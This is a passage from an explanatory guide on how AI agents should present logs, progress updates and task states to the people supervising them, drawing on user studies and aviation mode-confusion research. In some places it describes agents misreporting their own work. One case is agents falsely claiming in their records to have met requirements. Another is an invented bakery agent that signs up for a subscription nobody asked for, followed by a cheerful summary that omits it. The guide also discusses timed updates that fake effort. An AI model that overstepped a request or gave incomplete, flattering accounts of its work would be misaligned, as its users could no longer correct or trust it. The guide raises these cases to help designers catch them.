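The researchers then built the checklist into a better interface, with links from each item to the evidence, and tested it on twelve new people. When these people caught an error, they took about 230 seconds, compared with 271 in the ordinary interface. They judged 77% of answers correctly, compared with 73%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their confidence averaged 4.82 out of 7, up from 3.64.

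Green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, even if the claim was false. A product that relied on the agent's word would do the same. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends that a display never use "verified" on its own, but also state who or what did the check, what the evidence was, and how independent the check was. For example, "Total $380, from the shop's checkout page" meets most of that standard.

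### Overload in commercial agents

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, compared what companies promise with what beginners experience. They sorted the advertised uses of 102 products into three categories: operating other software, creating things such as slides, and research or advice. Then they watched 31 people use either OpenAI's Operator or Manus, another commercial agent. All were new to agents, though most used chatbots often. In an hour-long video call, each person thought aloud while working for up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, drawn from planning a holiday, making a slide deck and budgeting $2,000 for personal development.

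Most people managed the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be simple, and many were impressed. The researchers nonetheless found five barriers:

1. People couldn't tell what the agent was able to do or what it needed from them. When Operator asked one user to take over and sign in, the user thought it was handing the job back.
2. The agents expected trust, for instance with passwords, before they had earned it.
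3. They didn't adapt to how closely each person wanted to be involved.
4. They produced more communication than people could handle.
5. They were poor at noticing that they were stuck, or that their work was unfinished.

The fourth barrier is the most relevant to how much detail to show. Manus showed a detailed log of its every action, which one participant called "just too much to take." Some people wanted only the final result and others wanted regular updates, but both groups found the logs hard to read because the important milestones were mixed in with dense entries that all looked alike. A setting for "more" or "less" detail would not have fixed that, because readers would still have to search for the important lines in a shorter log if every line looked the same.

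Operator had the opposite fault, often freezing without an error message when a website blocked it. Across both agents, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one such operational failure, and many didn't realize Operator was failing. Some blamed the website or their own computer's security settings.

Both products have changed since the study, which had no comparison group and so can't show how much the logs harmed anyone's decisions. The researchers recommend emphasising milestones and collapsing routine actions. Deciding what counts as a milestone requires some idea of what a supervisor needs to know.

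### Three levels of transparency

Researchers who study pilots and other operators call this knowledge *situation awareness*: knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues used this idea to develop the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts the information an agent should show into three levels.

| Level | What it covers | What the bakery owner might see before payment |
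|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal, current action and plan | "Filling in an order at shop C. Payment is next." |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan | "Shop C is the cheapest that can deliver this week." |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how uncertain it is | "The bags should arrive on Friday, but the shop doesn't guarantee the date." |

Experiments usually add the levels one at a time: one group sees level 1, another sees levels 1 and 2, and a third sees everything. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), people directed a team of unmanned vehicles with an agent that recommended plans. Their performance and trust rose as the agent showed more information, but their workload did not.

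Other results are less consistent. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that when people had little other information, seeing an agent's reasons made them less complacent about its suggestions. Further detail that made the situation more ambiguous removed this benefit. Another US Army experiment found no significant differences in situation awareness or workload between the levels.

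A systematic review of 17 experiments, part of van de Merwe's dissertation *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to an agent's proposals or supervised its work. Whether transparency helped, and how much, varied with the task, the type of agent, and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. The dissertation also describes an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. Transparency affected their situation awareness and performance, but not their workload.

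These findings look more favourable than those from the apartment experiments, perhaps because the navigators saw the system's planned response to the ships in front of them, while the apartment participants saw the workings of a formula that stayed the same for every apartment. The navigators were also trained professionals. Most participants in this research sat at a console for the whole task, so the results apply better to an owner who is about to approve a payment than to one who comes back an hour later.

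A designer can't use the levels to decide what to put first. An outcome belongs to level 3, but "this payment can't be refunded" may be the most important thing on the screen.

### A procedure for progressive disclosure

*Progressive disclosure* means showing a short account first and further detail only on request. It lets a designer keep the whole record without making anyone read it. For a finished run, the procedure could go like this:

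1. List what the user asked for, including limits such as a budget or a deadline.
2. Mark every step in the log that the agent can't undo, that failed in a way that still affects the result, or that went beyond or against the request.
3. Write the first line from the result and all the marked steps, with the most costly first.
4. Behind one click, put each requirement with the evidence for it, the assumptions the agent made, and the main options it ruled out.
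5. Below that, keep the complete log, and link every item above to the steps it came from.

The opening must include every marked step. A page that failed to load once and worked on the second try can be left in the log, but a check that the agent could not complete must appear in the opening. A run with fifteen marked steps will have a long opening, which is appropriate because the run went badly.

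Ordinary code can do much of the marking, since it can detect payments, deletions, sent messages and error codes. Departures from the request are harder to mark because that requires comparing what the agent did with what the user wanted. A second model can help if it is asked a specific question about each requirement, but it raises some false alarms, as in the test by Park and colleagues.

The first layer also depends on the reader's role. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that users see consequential steps and the current state first, while auditors need policy versions, permissions and overrides. An affected person, such as a supplier who lost the bakery's order, should see only the action that involves them, its stated basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

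### A 40-step log in three layers

Suppose the bakery's agent has finished and its log has 40 steps. All the details are invented.

| Steps | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Searched for suppliers |
| 3–14 | Opened twelve shop pages |
| 15–26 | Read prices and delivery times |
| 27–28 | Tried twice to open shop C's food safety sheet, which didn't load |
| 29–33 | Filled the basket and entered the address |
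| 34 | Clicked "Subscribe and continue" |
| 35–37 | Chose shipping and checked the total |
| 38 | Paid $380 |
| 39–40 | Saved the order number and the receipt |

This table is already kinder than a real log, which would give each step its own line. Steps 27, 28, 34 and 38 need marking: two failed attempts at one check, a monthly subscription that the owner never asked for, and a payment. The first layer reports all of them:

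> The agent paid $380 for 2,000 paper bags from shop C, due on Friday. This order will repeat every month unless you cancel it. The agent could not confirm that the bags are safe for food.

The second layer opens on request:

> The total on the checkout page was $380 including shipping, which is within your $400 budget (step 37). The shop lists delivery for this Friday, but the date isn't guaranteed (step 35). I couldn't confirm that the bags are food-safe because the safety sheet failed to load (steps 27–28). I assumed you wanted 2,000 plain brown bags. I ruled out shop B, which charges $300 but needs five weeks, and your usual supplier, which charges $320 but is out of stock until next month.

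The third layer is the log itself, with times, page addresses and screenshots. Clicking "steps 27–28" should open it at step 27.

An owner who got only the log and read ten of its 40 lines at random would have a 25% chance of seeing the subscription and about a 0.2% chance of seeing all four marked steps (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37). People don't skim at random, but a log in which "Subscribe and continue" looks like every other click does little to help them notice it.

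Letting the model write the first layer without constraints is an easy mistake. It might produce "Your bags are on the way! Ordered from shop C, arriving Friday, and well within budget." Each statement is true or nearly true, but the message omits the subscription, which the owner would discover on next month's bank statement.

### Signs of too much and too little

Users rarely report that a display has the wrong amount of detail. Their behaviour is more informative.

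| Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|
| They accept results within seconds, without scrolling. | They interrupt the agent to ask what it is doing or why. |
| They miss an error that is plainly on the screen. | They open the full log on most runs. |
| They ask the agent to summarise what it has just shown them. | They redo the task themselves to check it. |
| They can describe the plan but not the result. | They blame themselves or their computer for the agent's failures. |

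Some of these signs are ambiguous. Quick acceptance may mean that the first line is excellent or that the user has given up reading. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". People may also want less detail as they come to trust an agent, whether or not the agent deserves that trust.

A designer can tell these cases apart by planting errors in test runs. If people miss an error shown in the first layer, that layer is too long or puts things in the wrong order. If they catch those errors but miss the ones shown in the second layer, some kinds of information need to move to the first. The test should also include runs without errors, because a display full of warnings could make people reject good work.

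### If nobody opens the lower layers

Progressive disclosure has a weakness: users seldom ask for more. Most people in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened a link to a source. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested their three summaries, people turned to the full record only 14 times in about 100 reviews, and half the participants never used it. The more detailed layers may therefore mostly protect the designer, who can claim to have disclosed everything.

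The objection is right about anything that could change the user's decision, so the marked steps belong in the first line. Whoever writes the marking rules has to anticipate the kinds of harm that could occur, because most users will never see a kind that the rules leave out.

It is less convincing as a reason to drop the lower layers, because how often people open them depends partly on the design. *HANSEL* (2026) points out that when an agent's record and its source pages are in separate places, users have to find the relevant part and work out the connection themselves. All twelve participants used the record at some point in the later interface from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, which linked each requirement to its place in the record. But checking was the whole purpose of that study, so ordinary users would probably open the record less often.

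People may also neglect a layer that would help them. In the music experiment, participants rarely consulted the overview of how the system worked, yet half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Kulesza and colleagues suggest starting from a concrete case and letting people "drill up" to the general account. The bakery owner might never drill up for paper bags. But if the subscription charge appears again, the owner will want to know exactly what the agent clicked, so step 34 has to be available.

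## Reporting progress during a long run

A *progress update* is a message during a run about what the agent has done, found or started. While the agent is working, the owner has to decide whether to keep watching, do something else or step in, and an update helps only if it arrives in time for that decision. A summary of a finished run can wait until the owner has time to read it.

### What people do when nothing happens

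Most design advice on waiting goes back to a 1968 paper by Robert Miller and to the limits of about one and ten seconds that Jakob Nielsen later popularized. Miller wanted computers to acknowledge a routine request within two seconds and a complex one within five. For waits longer than ten seconds, Nielsen advised telling people when the task should finish, especially when waits vary a lot. Podelko (2019), a performance engineer who has reviewed this research, thinks the limits are real but fuzzy, and notes that most researchers put the longer limit somewhere between five and ten seconds.

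Podelko also describes a 1997 experiment by Peter Bickford. A computer responded almost instantly 27 times, then took two minutes to perform the same operation. Within 8.5 seconds, half of the participants had walked out or hit the reboot switch. A watch-shaped cursor kept people there about 20 seconds longer, an animated cursor kept them for more than a minute, and a progress bar kept them until the end. The 27 quick responses probably made the silence more alarming than usual, but someone used to a chatbot that replies in seconds is in much the same position when they first give an agent a long task.

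An hourglass cursor looks the same whether the program is running or has crashed. Myers (1985), in *Percent-Done Progress Indicators to Enhance User Interfaces*, pointed out that a progress indicator normally moves only when the program reports progress, so it stops if the program does. Many of today's spinners have the same problem as the hourglass because the animation can keep turning after the work has stopped.

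Myers had 48 people each try two versions of a simplified transport management system. They rated the versions with progress indicators higher, and 86.1% liked the indicators, which matches 31 of the 36 people who saw one. People without an indicator showed no significant preference between constant and variable waits, though Myers had expected them to prefer constant waits, as earlier research had found.

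### Why a percentage misleads

A progress bar needs a total. A program that copies 200 files can count them before it starts, but an agent discovers much of its work along the way. Suppose the bakery's agent has checked 10 of 20 shops and then finds a trade directory with 30 more. Its progress falls from 50% to 20%, although it has lost no work. If the software holds the bar at 50% to hide the drop, the bar no longer shows what share of the shops the agent has checked.

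Counting steps can mislead even when the plan stays fixed. *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025), an article of design advice, describes a plan with 100 steps, 80 of them trivial. If the trivial steps come first and take half a minute each, and the other 20 take ten minutes each, then after 40 minutes the agent will have finished 80% of the steps but used only about 17% of the total time. Nielsen recommends weighting steps by estimated time, and considers percentage bars useful mainly for waits of ten seconds to ten minutes. On a ten-hour task, a bar would take half an hour to reach 5%.

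Weighting by time only helps if someone can estimate the time. Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict the length of a wait from the prompt and the first signs of activity. The predictions were too inaccurate to use, tended to be too long, and depended heavily on the model and platform. They suspect that branching and backtracking make agents harder to forecast than, say, a compiler.

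Past runs give a rougher but more realistic estimate. Suppose ten earlier supplier searches took 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 80, 95, 110, 150 and 240 minutes. The median is 75 minutes, but one run took over three times as long. Leaving out the fastest and slowest runs gives a range of 50 to 150 minutes, which is less precise than the median but more likely to be right.

The system also has to update its estimate as time passes, using only the earlier searches that lasted longer than the current one has so far. After two hours, only two of the ten earlier searches meet that condition, and the midpoint between their durations is 195 minutes. The best guess is therefore that 75 minutes remain, the same as at the start. Subtracting the elapsed time from the original median would instead put the end of the search 45 minutes in the past.

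A list of steps works better than a progress bar when it's hard to predict how long a task will take. In *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)*, Yocco recommends one for long or risky tasks, with each step marked as complete, in progress or pending. If a money transfer is slow, for example, the user can see that the delay is in the currency conversion. The system must be able to add steps, though, and should give the reason for each addition, or the list will have the same fault as the bar.

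### Silence against an update every five seconds

The best experiment on agents' progress updates is *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), in which 45 people sat in a stationary, full-size car mock-up with a voice assistant and a tablet. Each person completed eight tasks, four of them while also using mouse clicks to keep a simulated car in its lane.

In the shorter task, people asked the assistant for a route to work with a stop at a fast-food restaurant or bakery. It took three steps and finished in 26 seconds. In the longer task, they asked it to navigate to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to plan a charging stop if the battery would run low. It took six steps and finished in 45 seconds.

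For half the tasks, the assistant made a clicking sound, displayed "I am planning" and then stayed silent until it gave its full answer. For the other half, it also reported a step or a result every five seconds, aloud and on the screen. For example, it reported that it had found Lukas Bergheim in the contacts. Both versions took the same time to finish speaking.

People rated the version with updates as much faster than the silent one. On a seven-point scale, its speed rating was 5.19 against 4.10 for the shorter task (26 seconds) and 4.97 against 3.62 for the longer one (45 seconds). The longer wait also lowered its rating less, by 0.22 points compared with 0.48 for the silent version.

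Kirmayr and colleagues report an effect size of 1.01 for perceived speed, 0.54 for user experience, 0.38 for trust and −0.26 for task load. An effect size expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The usual formula for this design, which divides the test statistic by the square root of the number of people, gives 1.14, 0.49, 0.31 and −0.33 when applied to the paper's own statistics. The exact values are therefore a little uncertain, but perceived speed has by far the largest effect in both sets.

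The smaller effects deserve some caution. Trust rose by about 0.3 points out of seven, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.60. Task load fell by roughly four points out of 100, although the researchers had expected frequent interruptions to raise it. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to lower frustration. Ratings of mental demand and time pressure didn't change significantly, so the updates made the wait less annoying but did not clearly reduce the effort involved. Driving made no consistent difference to these results.

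Several features of the study limit what a designer can take from it:

- All the participants came from one car company, though from several departments.
- The replies were scripted and contained no mistakes. Participants read their requests aloud from a screen, and the researchers had told them that the study wasn't about how well the AI performed.
- No version gave a bare sign of life, such as "still working on it" every five seconds.

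The last gap matters most for design. Kirmayr and colleagues argue that updates need to contain information, citing earlier research in which merely announcing a delay was not enough. They may well be right, but their experiment compared informative updates with silence, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the information and how much from hearing anything at all. The silent version also delivered all its information in one long speech, which one participant called a "complete dump".

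The fact that the assistant made no mistakes matters most for interpreting the results on trust. Of the user experience ratings, those for how well the assistant handled risks improved most, even though both versions followed a script and handled the same risks. If the assistant had found the wrong Mr Bergheim, people who received updates could have noticed more than 20 seconds sooner than people using the silent version. Nobody knows whether they would have noticed, or whether the friendly stream of results would have made them less alert.

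### Detail that falls and comes back

After the tasks, Kirmayr and colleagues interviewed all 45 participants about how much an assistant should say. Most wanted a lot of detail at first and less once the assistant had proved reliable. "With more trust, it can say less," one said. Participants still wanted to hear more when a request was new to the assistant, ambiguous or risky. Several mentioned emails and contacts as areas where a mistake could be serious, while for a fast-food stop the assistant could pick the quicker option.

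Participants disagreed about whether updates should change when music was playing or passengers were present. Some wanted a single summary at the end so that the assistant wouldn't talk over a podcast, and others wanted the same updates regardless. Since no rule could suit both groups, many asked for a mute button. People expressed all these wishes after an hour in a mock-up, and they could want something quite different after a month of daily use.

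Software that reports less detail as an agent becomes more reliable needs a way to measure reliability. Kirmayr and colleagues suggest signals such as how often people accept, interrupt or correct the agent. Acceptance is a poor signal on its own. If a bakery owner approved every order without looking, the software would rate the agent as highly reliable and give the owner less of the information needed to notice mistakes. Corrections and checked results are better evidence, but they accumulate slowly. An agent that makes a mistake in one run out of five still has an 11% chance of completing ten runs in a row without one (0.8¹⁰).

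It is safer to shorten only the routine messages, and to do so separately for each kind of task. After twenty good orders from the same shop, the owner probably doesn't need to hear that the agent has opened the shop's website. However good its record is, the agent should still report in detail when the shop is new, the price is outside the usual range, or a step can't be undone.

### Waits of a minute or two

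Kirmayr and colleagues limit their conclusions to runs of up to about a minute, and doubt that a steady stream of updates would work for longer ones. Pu and colleagues studied somewhat longer waits, when people can neither watch comfortably nor get much else done. In their test of Sidecar, the side chat that lists an agent's unspecified choices, 16 participants built small web tools or generated short videos. The 119 recorded waits had a median length of just over a minute.

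| During the waits | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt they made progress on the task (median, out of 7) | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Without Sidecar, people texted, shopped and answered their managers' questions while the agent ran. They still had to keep track of the agent, because it might finish or get stuck at any moment. One person described this as "your vigilance is everywhere". People drifted away more often during video generation, where the screen showed little beyond a spinner, than during programming, where they could at least watch code appear.

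Six people used Sidecar to catch an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised halfway through that the agent was building the wrong sort of game and stepped in. Without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared.

The doubled mental demand came partly from the timing and technical level of the suggestions. People liked suggestions about what the agent was currently doing, but those about later steps felt like a second job. One participant followed up on a suggestion, then got another, and ended up in a "loop" of thinking ahead. A designer with no coding background got questions about an algorithm when she wanted to know where the agent had found the font.

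The study doesn't show that people should always fill a wait. It measured where people's attention went and how they felt, not whether the finished apps and videos were better. Each task lasted about 15 minutes, nobody had a real stake in the result, and five people said novelty had affected how much they used Sidecar. In the earlier interviews, one person objected that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". An update during a short wait should therefore be easy to ignore. Pu and colleagues learned this from an early version, in which cards appeared and vanished so conspicuously that people couldn't help looking at them.

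### Effort on display

Updates can also please people for a reason that has little to do with the information they provide. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) built an imitation travel website and had 266 people search it for the same flight. Some got results at once, and the rest waited 10 to 60 seconds. Half of those who waited saw only a progress bar, while the others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of fares coming in.

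Although everyone received identical results, people who saw the list rated the service's value 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. The advantage appeared at every length of wait. In a second experiment, 118 people used both an instant site and a slow one and then chose between them. When the slow site showed its supposed work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a bar, 42% preferred it after the shorter wait and 23% after the longer one.

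Buell and Norton call this the labor illusion. A company could exploit it by slowing its agent down and filling the time with lively messages. The travel site did this. It wasn't searching for anything, and its animation was stretched to fit the wait. The updates in the car experiment also ran on a timer, which shows that a convincing script can raise trust even with no real work behind it. A rise in trust therefore doesn't prove that an agent's updates are useful.

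The Oxford Internet Institute's *Progress bar blues* describes research from Carnegie Mellon University which suggests that a progress bar should understate progress at the beginning and speed up towards the end, because users then feel that the process is accelerating. This is fairly harmless during a software installation, since the user has nothing to decide. But an agent's user may be deciding whether to cancel. A bar that shows 20% when the software has calculated 40% could lead them to the wrong choice.

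An update is informative if it would have been different had the work gone differently. "Shop C can't deliver before June" is informative because it depends on what the agent found. "Searching hundreds of suppliers for the best deal" isn't if it appears whether the agent opens two hundred pages or two. The same sentence can be informative or not, depending on what triggers it. "Checking the food safety sheet" is informative if the software sends it because the agent has opened the sheet, but not if a timer sends it eight seconds into every run.

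Designers can find progress messages that don't reflect the agent's actual work by stopping the agent halfway through a test run or disconnecting one of its tools. If cheerful updates keep appearing, users can't tell from them that the run has failed. Informative updates can still mislead users if the agent is wrong, so a fair test also includes runs with a planted mistake and counts how many people step in. If the updates increase trust but not the number of people who step in, they have made the product more pleasant to use but not safer.

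### What to send, how often and where

How often a system should report progress depends mostly on how long the run lasts, because that determines whether anyone is watching. An update every five seconds for two hours would produce 1,440 messages.

| Length of run | What to show | How often | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds, up to about a minute | The current step and each result | Every 5 to 10 seconds, as steps finish | The screen or voice the user is already using |
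| Minutes | Steps done and under way, and choices the user didn't specify | When a step ends or a choice comes up | The same page, with one notification at the end |
| Hours | First the agent's reading of the request and a time range, then findings and counts | On the page at each milestone, and by notification only for trouble, a changed estimate or the end | A page the user can open at any time, and a phone or desktop notification |
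| Days | The same, with the original request and the money spent so far | One summary a day at an hour the user picks, plus anything urgent | Email or a work chat for the summary, and a phone notification for urgent problems |

Only the first row is based on an experiment that tested updates of this kind, and Kirmayr and colleagues fixed the interval at five seconds instead of comparing several. The second row draws on the Sidecar study. The rows for hours and days follow Nielsen's advice and common sense, so they are a starting point for testing.

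Nielsen suggests that an agent starting a run of several hours show the user its understanding of the task, a time range, a spending limit, what will count as finished and what it won't do. For a marketing team ordering 1,500 versions of a newsletter, the summary might list a time range of six to ten hours, a $220 spending limit and a rule against emailing customers. The user can then correct a misunderstanding in the first minute, when little work has been lost.

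During the run, the agent should use milestones to tell the user what it has learned. Nielsen's example of a useless update is that the agent has downloaded paper 245, which shows that it is busy but not that it is making progress. "The first 50 papers make three main arguments against your hypothesis" would let a researcher who notices a mistake intervene. Yocco's pattern for wording an update is a verb, the specific thing the agent is working on, and the limit it is working within. "Checking prices at shops C and D for bags under $400" reminds the user of the budget and shows that the agent has remembered it.

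An agent should rank its notifications by urgency, because users who get an alert for every step will soon silence their phones. If the agent can't continue without the user, Nielsen would send a phone notification at once, an email after 30 minutes and a text message after two hours. If the agent can continue but an answer would improve the result, a note inside the application is enough, followed by an email after four hours. Completion notices should arrive when the user prefers, and not at 2 a.m. unless the user has asked for that.

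Many people will read only the last message. Yocco has studied insurance underwriters who produce dozens of quotes a day and switch to their email while the software works. If they expect a premium of $500 to $600, they accept $550, but they want to know the reason for $900. By then the note about a high-risk surcharge has disappeared with the progress display, so they work out the quote by hand. Updates should therefore stay readable after the run, in the lower layers of the final summary.

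### Stalls and changed estimates

The software should detect stalls itself so that users don't have to notice that messages have stopped. If updates arrive every 30 minutes and a run can freeze at any moment, a user will wait 15 minutes on average after a freeze before the next update is due. To detect stalls, the software should compare how long each step takes with earlier steps of the same kind, because ten minutes is normal for a test suite but not for a page load.

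If the software flags any step that takes longer than 95% of similar past steps, one healthy step in 20 will set off a false alarm, so a healthy run of 40 steps will have two on average. A 99.9% threshold would cause a false alarm in only about one such run in 25 (40 × 0.001 = 0.04), but the software would take longer to detect real stalls and would need records of thousands of steps to set the limit. A sensible compromise is to change a line on the page when a step passes the lower threshold and send a notification when it passes the higher one.

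A message about a stall should say what has stopped, when it stopped, what the agent will do next and whether the result will be worse. Yocco contrasts "I could not check your calendar" with one that names the broken calendar connection and promises another attempt in 30 seconds. The user can tell from the second message whether there is anything to fix. An experiment in *Information Technology Progress Indicators* found that an explanatory message improved people's perceptions of a stalled progress bar. A company might abuse this effect, so the explanation should come from the error the software recorded, not from a stock of soothing phrases.

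When an estimate changes, the system should show the user the old estimate, the new one and the reason. It can show small changes within the original range on the page without sending a notification. If the new estimate goes beyond that range, the system should notify the user, who may have planned around the original range. The notification should also include the user's options, such as narrowing the task or taking what is ready.

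Nielsen warns that people hate to stop a run they have already waited 20 hours for, even if it is going badly. Stopping is easier if the system shows them which work they could keep. If the agent spent 15 hours collecting data and five hours analysing it badly, they can keep the data and lose only the five hours of analysis.

### A two-hour run

At 13:00, the bakery owner gives the agent a new task: find three suppliers that can provide 500 food-safe cake boxes a month for under $0.60 each, including shipping, but don't order anything. The owner then goes back to the ovens. The names and numbers are invented, and the time range comes from the ten earlier searches.

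| Time | Where | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | Page | "I'm looking for three suppliers of food-safe cake boxes, 500 a month, for under $0.60 each including shipping. I won't order anything. Searches like this usually take between 50 minutes and two and a half hours, so expect results between 13:50 and 15:30." |
| 13:04 | Page | "Found 24 shops that sell cake boxes. Checking each one's price, shipping and food safety information." |
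| 13:35 | Page | "Checked 13 of 24 shops. Only one meets all your limits so far, because shipping pushes most of the others over $0.60. At $0.65, four more would qualify." |
| 13:50 | Page and phone | "Cake boxes: this will take longer than I said. Few shops meet your price, so I've added 18 wholesalers. I've checked 20 of 42 and now expect to finish between 14:40 and 15:45. If you'd rather skip the wholesalers, I can finish by about 14:00." |
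| 14:22 | Page | "BoxDirect's website stopped responding at 14:12. I'm checking the other shops and will try it again at 14:30." |
| 15:00 | Page and phone | "Cake boxes: I found two suppliers that meet your limits, not the three you asked for." |

The phone buzzes twice in two hours. The change at 13:50 triggers a notification because 15:45 is outside the range the owner saw at the start. A progress bar would have dropped from 83% to 48% then, with no explanation. The new estimate is based on the agent's pace. It checked 20 shops in 46 minutes, or 2.3 minutes each, so the other 22 should take about 51 minutes. The later end of the range allows time for slow websites and comparing the results.

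The message at 13:35 is the one most likely to save time. If the owner is willing to pay $0.65, they can say so, and the agent won't need the wholesalers. The message stays on the page because the agent can continue without an answer, but if many owners missed such messages, a designer might reasonably send it as a notification.

The software can fill in the times, the counts and the name of the unresponsive website from the log. The model has to write the sentence about shipping costs, so the page should link that sentence to the prices it is based on.

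The owner doesn't look at the results until half past five, after a busy afternoon and two other errands for the agent. Nielsen recommends opening with the original request, because by then people may have forgotten exactly what they asked for:

> At 13:00 you asked for three suppliers of food-safe cake boxes, 500 a month, for under $0.60 each including shipping. You told me not to order anything, and I haven't. Two suppliers meet all your limits: shop F at $0.54 and shop M at $0.58. Shop R charges $0.57, but its website doesn't say whether the boxes are food-safe. I checked 41 of 42 shops. BoxDirect's website was still down at 14:30, so I left it out.

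With the request at the top, the owner can quickly see that the agent is one supplier short and that phoning shop R might provide the third.

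## Showing whether the system is working, waiting or finished

Progress updates show the bakery owner how the work is going, but the owner first needs to know whether the agent needs anything from them. Suppose the agent is ordering paper bags and stops at 10:02 to ask which of two addresses the bags should be delivered to. The page reads "In progress", and the owner doesn't look at it properly until 11:30. By then the agent has waited 88 minutes for an answer that takes five seconds to give.

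The owner can also make the opposite mistake and believe that the agent has stopped to wait for approval when it is still working. They may then go and serve a customer, and miss the chance to stop it from paying $380 to the wrong shop. "In progress" is a poor label because it can describe both an agent held up by an unanswered question and one that is still acting.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

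Aviation researchers have for decades studied a similar problem called *mode confusion*, in which someone believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. A *mode* is a setting that changes what the machine does or what its controls and displays mean.

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, summarised their research on airline crews, which included surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. Pilots describing automation surprises asked questions like "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" Crews generally discovered that they had misunderstood the automation when the aircraft did something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays. By then they sometimes had little time to recover.

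Woods and Sarter found that the risk of such surprises was greatest when three conditions coincided: the automation acted without an instruction just beforehand, users had gaps in their understanding of it, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. An agent meets the first condition by definition, and most of its users meet the second. The designer has the most control over the third, feedback. Pilots' expertise usually kept these misunderstandings from doing harm, but a bakery owner has no comparable training.

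### The same digits in two modes

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. Its autopilot had two descent modes, one set as an angle in degrees and the other as a vertical speed in feet per minute. Both settings appeared in the same window, and the pilot switched modes with a button. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that "-3.3" in that window meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

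The captain had briefed an approach at 3.3 degrees. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the aircraft should have descended at about 800 feet per minute but descended at 3,300. About 45 seconds after starting down, it hit a mountain, and 87 people died.

The Commission could not determine for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. It thought it "quite probable" that the crew had confused the modes or set the wrong value, and very improbable that the control panel had malfunctioned. It also cited poor cross-checking between the pilots, a late change of approach that left them with a sudden heavy workload, and the lack of a ground proximity warning system. A clearer window might not have saved the aircraft.

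The name of the active mode would have appeared near the number, so the crew had the information to notice a mix-up. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) still criticised displays that, at a glance, could give a crew the wrong idea of what the automation was doing, and called for unambiguous units. Airbus later changed the display to show "-3300" for the same vertical speed, so that pilots could tell the modes apart by the number alone.

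Agents' displays can have the same fault. "Shop C, 2,000 bags, $380" could be an order waiting for the owner's approval or a receipt for an order the agent has already placed. A small grey tag reading "pending" or "done" would technically distinguish the two, like the mode name in the cockpit, but it is safer to put the state into the sentence: "Pay shop C $380 for 2,000 bags?" or "Paid shop C $380 for 2,000 bags."

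The A320's certification conditions also required the cockpit to show the active mode and any modes the pilot had armed to take over later. The position of the selection button did not count as showing them. Many agents have a setting that lets them act without asking. If the owner turned it on last week, a switch on a settings page is a poor reminder today, so the run's own page should show "Will pay without asking, up to $400" for as long as that is true.

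### What a state machine is

A *state machine* is a list of the states a system can be in and the moves allowed between them. The system is in exactly one state at a time. A terminal state has no moves out of it.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, gives a compact example. Its first version with task states, the Model Context Protocol (2025), started every task in "working" and allowed these moves:

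| From | To |
|---|---|
| Working | Input required, completed, failed or cancelled |
| Input required | Working, completed, failed or cancelled |
| Completed, failed or cancelled | Nothing, because these states are terminal |

There are 20 possible moves between five states (5 × 4), and this version allows eight of them. For each of the eight, a designer can decide how the label changes and whether the user gets a notification. The list also helps designers find bugs. If a display goes from "completed" back to "working", either there is a bug or someone has started a new run, which should have its own entry.

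### Two current standards

The Model Context Protocol moved tasks into an official extension in its 28 July 2026 version. The other main standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), reached version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. In *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) explains that the Model Context Protocol covers how an agent uses a tool, while A2A covers how one agent delegates work to another. Ghumare also sorts A2A's nine state values into groups, which also fit the Model Context Protocol's five states.

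| Group | Model Context Protocol | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Working | Submitted, working |
| Interrupted | Input required | Input required, authorisation required |
| Terminal | Completed, failed, cancelled | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected |
| Unspecified | None | Unspecified |

Among A2A's extra values, "submitted" means that the agent's software has accepted the task, but work may not have begun. "Authorisation required" means that someone needs to sign in rather than answer a question, and often only the account holder can do so. "Rejected" means that the agent has decided not to do the task, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* notes that it can decide this at the start or later on. The unspecified value means that the state is unknown, so a display should never show it as "working" just because that is the most common state.

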